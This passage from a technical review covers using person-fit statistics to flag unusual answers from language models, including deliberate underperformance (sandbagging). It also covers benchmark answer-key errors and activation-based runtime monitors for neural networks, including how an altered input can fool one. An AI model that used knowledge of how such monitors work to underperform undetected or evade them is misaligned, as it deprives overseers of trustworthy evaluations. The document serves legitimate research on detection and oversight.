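Misfit also appears when nobody has asked a model to sandbag. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, gave 71 language models 100 multiple-choice questions on each of 11 medical topics. They dropped questions that did not seem to measure the same ability as the rest of their topic, leaving 31 to 69 per topic. They then fitted a two-parameter model to each topic and calculated a person-fit statistic, $Z_h$, for each language model on each topic. As with $l_z$, large negative values mean misfit, and their cutoff was −1.96.

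Misfitting pairs occurred at every level of accuracy, but low-ability pairs had more extreme values. Among pairs with an ability below −1, most of those with at least three correct answers to very hard questions (ones that fewer than 20% of the models answered correctly) fell below the cutoff. In an appendix, Luo and colleagues attribute this misfit mainly to "format brittleness", meaning that the model responds to the surface form of a question instead of its medical content, but in the main text they leave the cause open.

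A correct answer to a very hard question lowers a weak model's $Z_h$ no matter how the model produced it. The link between these successes and misfit therefore follows largely from how the statistic is defined, and the data do not establish format brittleness.

Guessing could produce the same result. The two-parameter IRT model has no minimum chance of success, even though these were multiple-choice questions. For a language model of ability −1.5 and a question with difficulty 2 and discrimination 1.5, it predicts about a 0.5% chance of success, but picking one of four options at random succeeds 25% of the time. On 12 such questions, the IRT model predicts an average of 0.06 correct answers, while guessing averages three. When fewer than 20% of language models get a four-option question right, random guessing does better than their average, presumably because a tempting wrong option attracts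 stronger models.

Not every weak model guesses, though. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 got 73.1% of the easiest questions right but only 2.6% of the hardest. Random choice among four options would get 25%, so the model probably chose the same tempting wrong answers as the others. A version of CodeLlama 7B, at the bottom of the ranking, scored below 25% even on easy questions (9.6%) and medium ones (13.7%). The scoring script rejected replies from which it could not extract one clear letter. If those counted as wrong, some of this model's failures may reflect badly formatted replies rather than misunderstood questions.

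Memorisation could also explain why a weak model answers a hard question correctly, if the test question was in its training data (contamination). Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, check for this by comparing a model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on paraphrases. A model that has the skill should do about equally well on both, while one that memorised the text should do better on the originals.

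Xiao and Cheng first tried this on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Training on the test questions raised accuracy on the originals by 18.7 percentage points relative to the paraphrases, after subtracting the gap for a clean model. Training only on the legitimate practice questions narrowed the gap by about 1 point. The subtraction is necessary because paraphrasing can make questions harder even for clean models, which lost about 21 points on one benchmark. The method misses models that memorised the paraphrases instead.

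Xiao and Cheng studied 47 public models on four benchmarks and found that contamination was mostly uniform across models. A second check confirmed excess contamination, relative to other models, in only 3 of the 188 model-benchmark pairs. Contamination shared by all models makes the questions look easier for the whole group, so it would rarely make one model stand out. It could still explain particular successes on the medical questions, which Luo and colleagues took from public benchmarks.

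More testing could separate these explanations. If a model is guessing, its accuracy on the hard questions should fall to chance over many shuffles of the options. A memorised answer should survive shuffling better than rewording. A brittle model should change its answers when only the layout changes, even on easy questions it can otherwise answer. Luo and colleagues used a single prompt template, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

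### Who belongs in the reference population

A pattern of answers is only unusual relative to some group, and a language model's answers can look unusual because the group consists of people. Strugatski and Alexandron (2025), in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, used this to look for students who cheat with chatbots. They had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each take a 22-question chemistry test and a 20-question university entrance test 20 times. They then mixed each chatbot's answers with those of human test-takers and calculated four statistics, including U3 and the number of Guttman errors.

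When chatbot answers made up 5% of the data, the chatbots had significantly higher misfit than the humans on every statistic and both tests. The questions that were hard for people were not always hard for the chatbots. But a significant difference between groups does not show that the statistics can reliably identify individual cheats, and Strugatski and Alexandron did not report how many students a cutoff would wrongly flag. The statistics would also miss a chatbot that answered everything correctly, because a perfect score contains no Guttman errors.

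The gap shrank as the share of chatbot answers rose, and at 25% most differences were no longer significant. One reason is that the chatbots' answers, like those of cheats in a human group, helped define what was normal. Another is that the researchers raised the share by cutting the number of humans from 380 to 60, and any difference is harder to establish in a smaller sample.

Answers can also misfit by being too predictable. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, studied a Korean survey in which people rate their own computer and smartphone skills. They calibrated its 14 questions on 6,245 adults and then had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, answer as 1,300 fictional people with matching demographics. For 12 of the questions, infit across the simulated respondents was between 0.45 and 0.68. The expected value is about 1,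 so these answers were more predictable than the human calibration implies. The other two questions, both about removing malware, had infit of 1.46 and 1.78. The model's answers implied that this task was far harder than people reported it to be.

A test for large negative $l_z$ values would tend to miss responses that are too orderly. Excessive order also does not reliably distinguish individual simulated respondents from real ones. When Song and Hong calculated infit for each respondent on the computer questions, 43% of the simulated people and 38% of the real ones fell below 0.70, which indicates overly orderly responses.

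The low infit largely disappeared when Song and Hong calibrated the questions on the simulated answers alone. This calibration spread the questions and answer categories further apart, which made such predictable answers look ordinary. Whether responses look abnormal can therefore depend on which answers were used to calibrate the scale.

A human reference population would be a poor choice for detecting sandbagging because honest models could fail the test just for not being human. Other language models are a better comparison, but they vary too. The three chatbots in Strugatski and Alexandron's study differed significantly from one another on most of the statistics. In the cohort that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assembled, 36 of the 192 models came from Alibaba, so one company's habits considerably influence what counts as normal. An honest model trained in an unfamiliar way might look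 suspicious, and the test would miss any kind of sandbagging common to most of the cohort.

### When the question is at fault

Sometimes a model's answers look odd because of an error in the benchmark. If the answer key to an easy question is wrong, strong models answer correctly but are marked wrong, so the question appears very hard. A weak model that happens to pick the keyed answer then appears to have solved a question far beyond its ability, which worsens its measured person fit.

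Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for such questions using the answers of 114 models to seven benchmarks. They used a four-parameter IRT model:

$$P_i(\theta) = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta - b_i)\big)$$

Here $c_i$ is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, $d_i$ is the chance that an extremely strong one does, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the probe. For each question they fitted the curve once with $d_i = 1$ and once with $d_i = 0$, and compared how well the two versions explained the answers:

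$$\Delta \ell_i = \ell_i(d_i = 0) - \ell_i(d_i = 1)$$

A positive value means that models become less likely to match the key as they get stronger. Of the 19,164 questions in the fit, 874 had a positive value. Of these, 81% were mislabelled or had no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of the remaining questions. Among the 200 questions with the highest values, leaving out the debatable ones, 95% were mislabelled. These figures depend on GPT-5.4, which judged each key after reading other strong models' arguments on both sides. It may share any misconception that is common among strong models.

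A positive value can also come from a sound question with a very tempting wrong option. Weak models guess and sometimes get the right answer, while stronger ones all choose the tempting option. Land and Bikel found this pattern in six graduate-level science questions whose answer keys they treated as correct. They recommend using the score to select questions for review, not to change answer keys automatically. The same pattern would make weak models look odd on Luo and colleagues' medical questions.

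Wrong answer keys seem to disturb IRT models in practice. When Land and Bikel tested how well their IRT model predicted held-out answers, it did worst on the parts of the benchmarks with the most suspected mislabels. Yet odd answers to mislabelled questions can still hint at how a language model was trained. On preference benchmarks, where a model picks the best of several responses, one model matched the suspect keys 78% of the time, while similar models averaged 38%. It may have seen the keys in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks.

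Safety benchmarks often have no answer key, but errors in automatic scoring can have the same effect as errors in a key. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from the same services more than once. The scores changed on a median of 2.8% of prompts with a stable classifier as the judge, but on 25% with TruthfulQA's judge, which compares the wording of each answer with reference answers. HarmBench's judge may be too lenient on some prompts, which would explain why HarmBench was the only benchmark on which allowing for a minimum chance of success improved the fit by one standard criterion. An auditor should therefore check the questions and the scoring that contribute most to a low $l_z$ before attributing it to the model.

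### One score for a whole test

Even a well-founded flag applies to the set of answers as a whole. In the HarmBench experiment, 196 answers produce one value of $l_z$. The auditor can list the answers that lowered it most, but a surprising answer is not necessarily unreliable. The most surprising answer in the set may be a weak model's correct answer to a hard medical question.

Calculating $l_z$ from a single question doesn't help. If a model of known ability has a 90% chance of answering correctly, $l_z$ is +0.33 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The value depends only on whether the answer was right and how likely a right answer was, so nobody can calculate it without knowing the correct answer. A person who asks a model a new question has neither an answer key nor a long test. To judge that one answer, a detector needs other evidence from the same run, such as the activations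 that produced it.

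## Activations that are unusual for the answer given

In 2018 and 2019, researchers built several detectors that check an image classifier's label by roughly estimating how improbable the classifier's activations are given that label. The detectors differ mainly in which features of the activations they record.

### Rare overall or rare for the label

The probability of the activations overall, $p(a)$, can be very different from their probability given the label, $p(a \mid y)$. Suppose a network labels 900 of 1,000 training photographs "cat" and the other 100 "dog". A detector records whether one neuron in an early layer is on or off.

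| | Labelled "cat" | Labelled "dog" | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron on | 855 | 1 | 856 |
| Neuron off | 45 | 99 | 144 |

A new photograph then switches the neuron on and gets the label "dog". The neuron switched on for 85.6% of all training images, but for only 1% of those labelled "dog". *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) therefore compares a new image mainly with training images that got the same label.

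This mismatch can only occur because one neuron doesn't settle the label. If $a$ stood for every activation in a layer, and each layer fed only the next one, the rest of the network would calculate the label from $a$ alone. Activations that had once led to "cat" would always lead to "cat", and for any $a$ that produces the label $y$,

$$p(a \mid y) = \frac{p(a)}{p(y)}$$

The two probabilities would then differ only by how common the label is. So activations can be typical of cats and still produce the label "dog" only if "typical" refers to a summary of the activations that doesn't fully determine the label. Detectors need such a summary anyway, because two photographs almost never produce exactly the same activations. Whether an answer counts as unusual therefore depends on both the summary and the network.

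### Stored on-off patterns

The simplest summary of a layer's activations records which neurons are on. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so each neuron in such a layer is either off (at zero) or on (above zero). *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a detector based on this summary for safety-critical applications such as automated driving. Its example is a scooter that a network classifies as a car.

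After training, the developers run the training images through the network again. For every image that the network classifies correctly, they store the on-off pattern of one layer near the output in a collection for that class. When the network labels a new image "car", the monitor checks whether the image's pattern is in the "car" collection and raises a warning if it isn't.

Exact matching would be too strict, so the monitor also accepts patterns that differ from a stored one in a few places. The number of places in which two patterns differ is their Hamming distance, and the margin is the largest distance the monitor accepts. With a margin of 1, a monitor that has stored 001 also accepts 101, 011 and 000. In a layer of 40 neurons, a margin of 2 means the monitor accepts 821 patterns for each stored one: the pattern itself, 40 with one change and 780 with two.

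Cheng and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a network that misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. At a margin of 2, the monitor flagged about 0.6% of images, and the network had misclassified 31.66% of those. So about 0.19% of all images were both flagged and misclassified, which is roughly 16% of all errors. The table shows the same calculation for each margin, per 10,000 images.

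| Margin | Images flagged | Flagged and wrong | Flagged but right | Share of the 119 errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 684 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 157 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 41 | 16% |

An image flagged at margin 2 is about 27 times as likely as an average image to be misclassified. But at that margin the monitor misses 100 of the 119 errors, because their patterns are within two changes of a pattern stored for the label the network gave. With no margin, the monitor catches most errors but raises about eight false alarms for each one it catches. Cheng and colleagues point out that the network may assign a high probability to a flagged label, but they did not test whether low softmax confidence would have caught the same errors.

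Another test used a network that recognises 43 types of German road sign. The monitor covered only the stop-sign class and only a quarter of the 84 neurons in the layer, chosen for their influence on the output. At a margin of 3, it flagged 4.58% of images, and the network had misclassified 54.54% of those. The network's error rate was 3.27% across all 43 classes, so it can't be used to work out what share of stop-sign errors the monitor caught. The sample may also have been very small, since the published percentages would fit 240 images, with 11 flagged and six of those misclassified.

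This method appeals to safety engineers partly because it makes no statistical assumptions. If the monitor raises a warning, the pattern is certain to be outside the stored collection and its margin, but an unfamiliar pattern can still lead to a right answer.

This is a check on $p(a \mid y)$ because it keeps a separate collection of patterns for each class. A later tutorial, *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023), describes a version that puts the patterns of all classes into one collection. That version would accept a scooter labelled "car" if its pattern matched one stored for motorcycles.

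### Nearest training images

A two-change margin treats all neurons alike and ignores how strongly each one is active. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) instead finds the training images with the most similar activations at each monitored layer and checks whether their labels support the answer.

For a new image, their method finds the 75 training images with the closest activations at each layer. It then takes each possible label $j$ in turn and counts how many of these neighbours, across all layers, have a different label. This count is the nonconformity:

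$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\ell} \#\{\text{neighbours of } x \text{ at layer } \ell \text{ whose label is not } j\}$$

The method judges whether a count is high using a calibration set, a few hundred labelled images not used in training. For each of these images, it calculates the nonconformity of the true label. The support for label $j$, $p_j(x)$, is the share of calibration images whose nonconformity is at least as high as $\alpha(x, j)$. The method predicts the label with the most support, and that label's support is the credibility of the prediction.

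Suppose a method that uses three layers finds 225 neighbours for a photograph, of which 150 are dogs and 75 are cats. The nonconformity of "dog" is 75 and that of "cat" is 150. If 30 of 750 calibration images have a nonconformity of 75 or more, "dog" has a credibility of 4%. If six have 150 or more, the support for "cat" is 0.8%. Papernot and McDaniel also define "confidence" as 1 minus the support for the runner-up, which here is 99.2%. The photograph is therefore much more like a dog than a cat, but it is a poor example of either.

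The share of neighbours labelled "dog" is closer to an estimate of $p(y \mid a)$, the probability of the label given the activations, than of $p(a \mid y)$. This matters for images far from everything in the training set. If a teapot's nearest neighbours are all dogs, "dog" gets high credibility no matter how far away they are. Credibility is also measured for the label the neighbours support best, which may not be the network's answer. The network and the neighbour method have similar accuracy, which suggests that they usually agree. On SVHN, a set of house numbers from street photographs, the network was right 90.6% of the time and the neighbour method 90.9%.

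Credibility was low on images unlike those in training. For a digit classifier, it averaged 6% on letters and 9% on digits rotated by 45 degrees. For the house-number network, it averaged 15% on pictures of animals and vehicles and 18% on rotated numbers. On ordinary images it should average about 50% or more, because it is a rank among such images. Mean softmax confidence was higher on all four sets, at 31% to 52%, but it is on a different scale, so the averages don't show which score better separates unfamiliar images from ordinary ones.

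Among ordinary test images, predictions with higher credibility were more often right. Papernot and McDaniel then looked for images where the method gave high credibility to a label that differed from the data set's. For some of these images, the data set's label was wrong or doubtful, such as a 4 labelled as a 9. Misfit on benchmark questions is likewise sometimes due to errors in the answer key.

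The neighbours can also help explain an answer. A network labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The ten closest training images in that class all showed basketball players, often with a similar-looking ball in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the ball, the label changed to "racket" and the neighbours showed tennis players. They suggest that the ball contributed to the first answer, alongside the racial bias that earlier researchers had identified in the network.

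Someone who knows about the check can try to get around it. In one test, Papernot and McDaniel altered images to make the activations in the first monitored layer resemble those of an image from another class. This changed the method's prediction for 19.6% of handwritten digits and 70.0% of house numbers, though many of the altered images had become ambiguous to people.

### Surprise as a measure for software testing

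Kim and colleagues developed their measures, which they call surprise adequacy, for a different purpose. Software testers want varied test inputs, and Kim and colleagues argue that variety should mean distance from what the network saw in training. A good set of test inputs should include some that resemble the training data and some that are very different, but no irrelevant ones, such as road signs for an animal classifier.

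One version compares two distances. The first is the distance from the new image's activations to those of the nearest training image with the same predicted label. The second is the distance from that training image to the nearest one with any other label. The surprise is the first divided by the second:

$$\text{DSA}(x) = \frac{\text{dist}_a}{\text{dist}_b}$$

If a photograph labelled "dog" is 6 units from the nearest training dog, and that dog is 4 units from the nearest cat, the surprise is 6/4, or 1.5. If the photograph were only 2 units from the dog, the surprise would be 0.5. Unlike credibility, this measure depends on how far away the nearest example is.

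The other version estimates $p(a \mid y)$ directly. It places a small bell curve around the activations of each training image with the predicted label and averages the curves to get a density, $\hat{f}(x)$. The surprise is the negative logarithm of that density:

$$\text{LSA}(x) = -\ln \hat{f}(x)$$

A density of 0.2 gives a surprise of 1.6, and a density of 0.002 gives 6.2. The calculation isn't feasible for all the neurons in a network, so Kim and colleagues use one layer at a time and drop neurons whose activations hardly vary.

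They first tested whether surprise goes with error on ordinary images. They sorted the test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, which has small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes, by surprise, and found that accuracy fell as they added more surprising images to the set. This agrees with the basic prediction of the misfit hypothesis, but they did not compare images with equal softmax confidence. The distance version of surprise rises near the border between two classes, where softmax confidence also tends to be low, so some of the relationship could reflect uncertainty that the output already shows.

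They also used adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that the network gets them wrong. The results depended heavily on the layer. For one attack on the MNIST network, the density version had an AUROC of 0.99 or more at each earlier layer but only 0.38 at the last hidden layer, where the altered images tended to score as less surprising than ordinary ones. The distance version reached 0.99 even at that layer. On CIFAR-10, the distance version detected the same attack best at the deepest layer, with an AUROC of 0.95. A developer therefore can't assume that one layer or one measure works in every case.

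A survey published the following year, *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), still listed the relationship between surprise and everyday mistakes as a question for future research.

### Distance from the class average

Estimating a density is easier if the activations of each class form a cloud of known shape. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, assume a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. They calculate the average activations $\mu_c$ for each class $c$ and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, that records how activations vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an image with activations $a$ to class $c$ is

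$$d_c^2 = (a - \mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu_c)$$

The covariance matters because an image can have an ordinary value for each neuron but an unusual combination of values. Suppose two neurons each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among dogs, and rise and fall together with a correlation of 0.9. An image with activations of 1.5 and 1.5 has a squared distance of 2.4. An image with activations of 1.5 and −1.5 has a squared distance of 45, even though each value is just as close to its average and the straight-line distance is the same.

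Lee and colleagues use the distance to the closest class at each layer, whereas matching $p(a \mid y)$ would require the distance to the class that the network predicted. In the last layer before the output this usually makes little difference, because choosing the closest class there is about as accurate as the network's prediction. In earlier layers the closest class may well differ from the predicted one. A photograph that the network labels "dog" but that has early activations typical of cats could then get a good score because those activations are close to the cat class. The method is therefore nearer to a test of whether the activations resemble any known class.

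Two additions improve the results. The detector first changes the image slightly to reduce the distance, which tends to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. It then combines the distances from several layers, using weights learned from examples.

Lee and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar test images passed, then measured the share of unfamiliar images that the detector caught. The network was trained on CIFAR-10, and the unfamiliar images were of house numbers. Softmax confidence caught 32.5% of them, and the distance at the last layer caught 54.5%. Changing the image raised the distance method's share to 92.3%, and also combining layers raised it to 96.4%.

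The best detection rates came from tuning the detector on examples of the unfamiliar images, which might not be available for a deployed system. Lee and colleagues set the weights and the size of the change to the image using 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 from the unfamiliar collection they were going to test. When they used adversarial examples in place of the unfamiliar images, the detection rate for house numbers fell from 96.4% to 75.8%. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, it fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. The detector still beat softmax confidence in both cases, but the lower figures are a better guide for a developer who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar image to expect.

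### Ranges of feature correlations

Sastry and Oore designed their detector to work without examples of unfamiliar inputs. It compares an input's activations with those typical of the predicted class, as in the dog example that introduced the misfit hypothesis.

Layers in an image network consist of channels, each of which is a grid showing where in the picture some feature is active. The detector summarizes a layer with a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels is active in the same places. To calculate one entry, the detector multiplies the two channels position by position and adds up the products. Suppose a channel for stripes has the values 0, 2, 1, 0 at four positions and a channel for fur has 1, 2, 0, 0. Their entry is 2 × 2 = 4, since only the second position has both features. If the fur values were 1, 0, 0, 2, the picture would contain the same amount of each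 feature, but the entry would be 0 because the two never appear in the same place.

The detector also calculates other versions of the matrix by raising each activation to a power between 2 and 10 before multiplying, then taking the matching root of the sum. This gives strong activations more influence than the many tiny ones.

For every class, the detector stores the lowest and highest value of each entry among the training images that the network assigned to that class. A new image's entry $v$ counts as a deviation only if it lies outside the range for its predicted label:

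$$\delta(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \min \le v \le \max \\ (\min - v)/|\min| & \text{if } v < \min \\ (v - \max)/|\max| & \text{if } v > \max \end{cases}$$

If the range for "dog" is 10 to 20, a value of 25 is a deviation of 0.25 and a value of 8 is a deviation of 0.2. The detector adds up the deviations in each layer, divides the sum by the average for that layer on held-out familiar images, and adds the results for all layers. The division keeps layers with many channels from dominating the total.

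Ranges are a crude substitute for a probability because they treat every value inside the range as equally normal, but they worked better than class averages and variances in most of Sastry and Oore's tests. Excluding pairs of very similar collections, the average detection rate was 95.7% with ranges and 89.9% with averages and variances. Sastry and Oore explain that the entries do not strictly follow a normal distribution, so a method that assumes they do makes some ordinary images look improbable.

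The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that the detector caught when 95% of familiar images passed. Each column names the dataset that the network was trained on. TinyImageNet contains objects from 200 classes, and LSUN contains indoor and outdoor scenes. Images from both were shrunk to the size of the training images.

| Unfamiliar images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
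| House numbers | 97.6 | 80.8 | – |
| TinyImageNet | 98.7 | 94.8 | 99.3 |
| LSUN | 99.6 | 96.6 | 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | – | 12.2 | 85.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32.9 | – | – |

The detector did very well on images that look nothing like the training data and badly on similar ones. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one, it caught 32.9% of the unfamiliar images, about the same as softmax confidence (33.3%). With the two reversed, it caught 12.2%, while flagging images at random would catch 5%. The objection that Li, Lu and colleagues raised may apply here, because CIFAR-100 includes buses and pickup trucks, which could share the features that a CIFAR-10 network uses to recognise trucks.

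Some of Sastry and Oore's high detection rates may depend on how they prepared the images. When they used cropped LSUN scenes instead of shrunken ones, detection fell from 99.6% to 89.8% for the CIFAR-10 network and from 96.6% to 64.8% for the CIFAR-100 network. Gram matrices capture texture well, and they found that early layers were the most informative, so the detector may have been responding partly to the texture that shrinking leaves behind.

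These results, like Lee and colleagues' results on unfamiliar images, measure how well a detector separates out-of-distribution images from familiar ones. When the network mistakes an ordinary cat for a dog, the image still counts as familiar, so flagging that mistake would count as a false alarm. A detector could therefore score perfectly on these tests without catching any errors on familiar images.

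*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) addresses errors more directly. Its monitor stores two sets of ranges for each class, one from images the network correctly assigned to that class and one from images it wrongly assigned there. The monitor accepts a new image if its activations fall only within the ranges for correct decisions, marks it as uncertain if they fall within both sets, and rejects it otherwise. To keep the ranges from covering large empty areas, the method first divides the activations into clusters and records separate ranges for each.

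The "uncertain" verdict shows how well a layer's activations separate correct decisions from wrong ones, which the other detectors don't show. If the ranges for correct and wrong decisions still overlap after the developers tighten them, the separation is poor, and moving a threshold won't fix it.

### Later developments

On-off patterns have since become practical for larger networks. Cheng and colleagues originally stored the patterns in a compact structure that could handle only about 200 neurons. According to Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, a team in 2023 instead stored them in ordinary arrays and compared them in parallel on graphics processors. That team also extended the method to convolutional layers, which do most of the processing in image networks, and achieved state-of-the-art detection of unfamiliar images.

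Most of these numbers come from small benchmark collections, which have drawn criticism. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, used a more realistic task in which a network sorts 15,675 photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and a healthy class. The unfamiliar images showed cars, textures and flowers. Flowers matter most in practice, because an orchard camera is likely to photograph them.

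Shah did not test any of the five methods from 2018 and 2019, but the results show that a method can work on a common benchmark and fail on other images. Softmax confidence separates unfamiliar images fairly well on CIFAR-10, but it had an AUROC of 0.42 on flowers and 0.48 on cars. Both are below chance, so the network tended to be more confident about the flowers than about the leaves. A detector could beat softmax confidence on a task like this and still be useless.

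The most successful practical method in Shah's comparison changed the network and used a score called energy, which combines the raw scores for all classes without converting them to probabilities. On the original network, energy did no better on flowers than softmax confidence, with an AUROC of 0.40. Shah then trained the network further on 1,600 unrelated images to give familiar and unfamiliar inputs different energies. The AUROC on flowers rose to 0.95, while accuracy on the leaves, averaged over the classes, fell from 93.4% to 92.3%.

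Shah argues that there is a limit to how well any score can work, including Lee and colleagues' distance, if it is taken from a network trained without unfamiliar images. The experiment supports this argument as it applies to scores based on the output. It does not settle whether activations in the original network's inner layers could already have shown that the flowers were unfamiliar.

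## How far the comparison between test answers and activations holds

The activation detectors of 2018 and 2019 have the same basic form as $l_z$, and the parts correspond as follows.

| Person fit | Activation check |
|---|---|
| A test question | A neuron, or a feature that combines several neurons |
| A right or wrong answer | How active the neuron is |
| One person's pattern of answers | The pattern of activations in one run of the network |
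| Total score or estimated ability | The output, such as the label "dog" |
| Ordinary test-takers | The reference set, such as training photographs labelled "dog" |
| A very low $l_z$ | A large distance from the reference set |

The comparison may still fail, because person fit depends on assumptions about tests. *The person response function as a tool in person-fit research* (Sijtsma and Meijer, 2001) states three of them formally. All the questions measure one ability, $\theta$. The chance of answering a question correctly never falls as ability rises. Among people of equal ability, the answer to one question does not depend on the answer to another. Under these assumptions, groups with higher total scores also have higher average ability, so the total score is a fair summary. To set a false alarm rate, testers also need an ordinary, stable group for comparison and knowledge of how the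 person-fit statistic varies among people who fit the model.

### Whether a neuron has a known direction

A test question has an answer key, so testers know in advance that a right answer is a sign of higher ability. There is no such key for a neuron's activity, so a detector has to learn from the reference set that, for example, high activity in a neuron for floppy ears fits the label "dog" but not "truck". The usual value may also be moderate, so that both higher and lower values are odd. Most of the detectors therefore learn what is usual for each label and count deviations in either direction.

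The comparison works best if each neuron always responds to the same kind of input. Anthropic (2023) argued that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, such as a neuron in an image network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If that network labelled a car "cat", the neuron would be about as active as it is for real cats, so its activity would not reveal the mistake.

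When a single neuron responds to unrelated things, such as cat faces and car fronts, the usual fix is to replace neurons with learned features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, cat faces and car fronts become separate features. But the detector then checks an approximation of the network and misses anything the autoencoder fails to rebuild.

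In late 2026, several researchers argued that neurons are easier to interpret than this repair assumes. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata examined the language model Qwen3-32B, whose neurons can take positive or negative values, and counted each sign as a separate "pole". Roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

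Cammarata credits better tools and newer models for the change, and argues that many apparent mixtures grew out of a single job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

Other work supports parts of this view. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as autoencoder features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given only these descriptions, a second model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Descriptions this good might eventually provide something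 like an answer key, an expectation for each neuron that does not come from the reference set. But Tigges, Kowal and colleagues also found that some neurons do have several roles. One neuron mainly handles Colorado but, in rare cases, also handles tornadoes. In a text about tornadoes, its activity could look like misfit even though it is normal.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in a Llama model adds "John" for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. A neuron like this has a clear direction but is of little use for detecting an unusual route to an answer, because it supports "John" whichever route the model took.

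*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) argues against the claim that neurons are clean. It measured how many neurons a model must keep for each token to stop its prediction error rising by more than 2.9%. Across 23 open models, larger models in the same family needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 per token and the largest about 286,000. Even if each neuron has one job, an activation pattern in a large model can therefore involve hundreds of thousands of jobs. The study didn't measure how many jobs each neuron has, so it doesn't directly test the 90% figure. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study for that.

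Another objection is that the findings may depend on the texts researchers use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether they would hold for gibberish, for attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and for patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. This matters for misfit detection because a detector has to work on unusual inputs, where a neuron that has one function on ordinary text may behave differently.

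The neuron findings also may not apply to hidden states, which many detectors for language models use. The neurons in this debate sit inside a layer, and each adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by its activation. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that concepts have little need to share these neurons, but that the hidden state probably holds more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. A single number in the hidden state would then not correspond to any one concept.

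Directions in the hidden state don't always have a consistent meaning either. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) steered a model by adding vectors to its activations. One vector produced a different behaviour at each of four strengths. A comparable test question would be one where a little more ability leads to one kind of answer and a lot more leads to an unrelated one. Hewitt found the vector by optimisation, and other directions may behave more simply.

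Much of this debate affects whether people can explain why a detector raised a flag. To raise one, the detector only needs activations that differ between good and bad outputs. Detectors from 2018 and 2019 found unfamiliar images without any information about what individual neurons did. Knowing what a neuron does can still help. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen for what they appeared to do generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

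### Whether activations are independent

Strong students tend to get more questions right, so success on one question predicts success on another. But testers assume that answers are independent among people of equal ability. The assumption fails if, for example, ten questions concern the same reading passage, because someone who misreads the passage may miss all ten.

Activations are more like those ten questions. Neurons in the same layer share an input, and later layers depend on earlier ones. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent related concepts.

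Fixing the output does not remove the dependence between activations and can even create it. This is because a network's activations produce its output, whereas in an IRT model ability influences the answers. Suppose two neurons switch on independently, each for half of all images, and the network gives the label "dog" whenever at least one is on. Among images labelled "dog", each neuron is on two thirds of the time. If they were independent within this group, both would be on in about 44% of the images. Both are on in only 33%, because whenever one is off, the other must be on.

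Ignoring dependence can cause many false alarms. Suppose a detector adds up 100 misfit scores, each with a variance of 1. If every pair of scores has a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the sum is

$$n\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]$$

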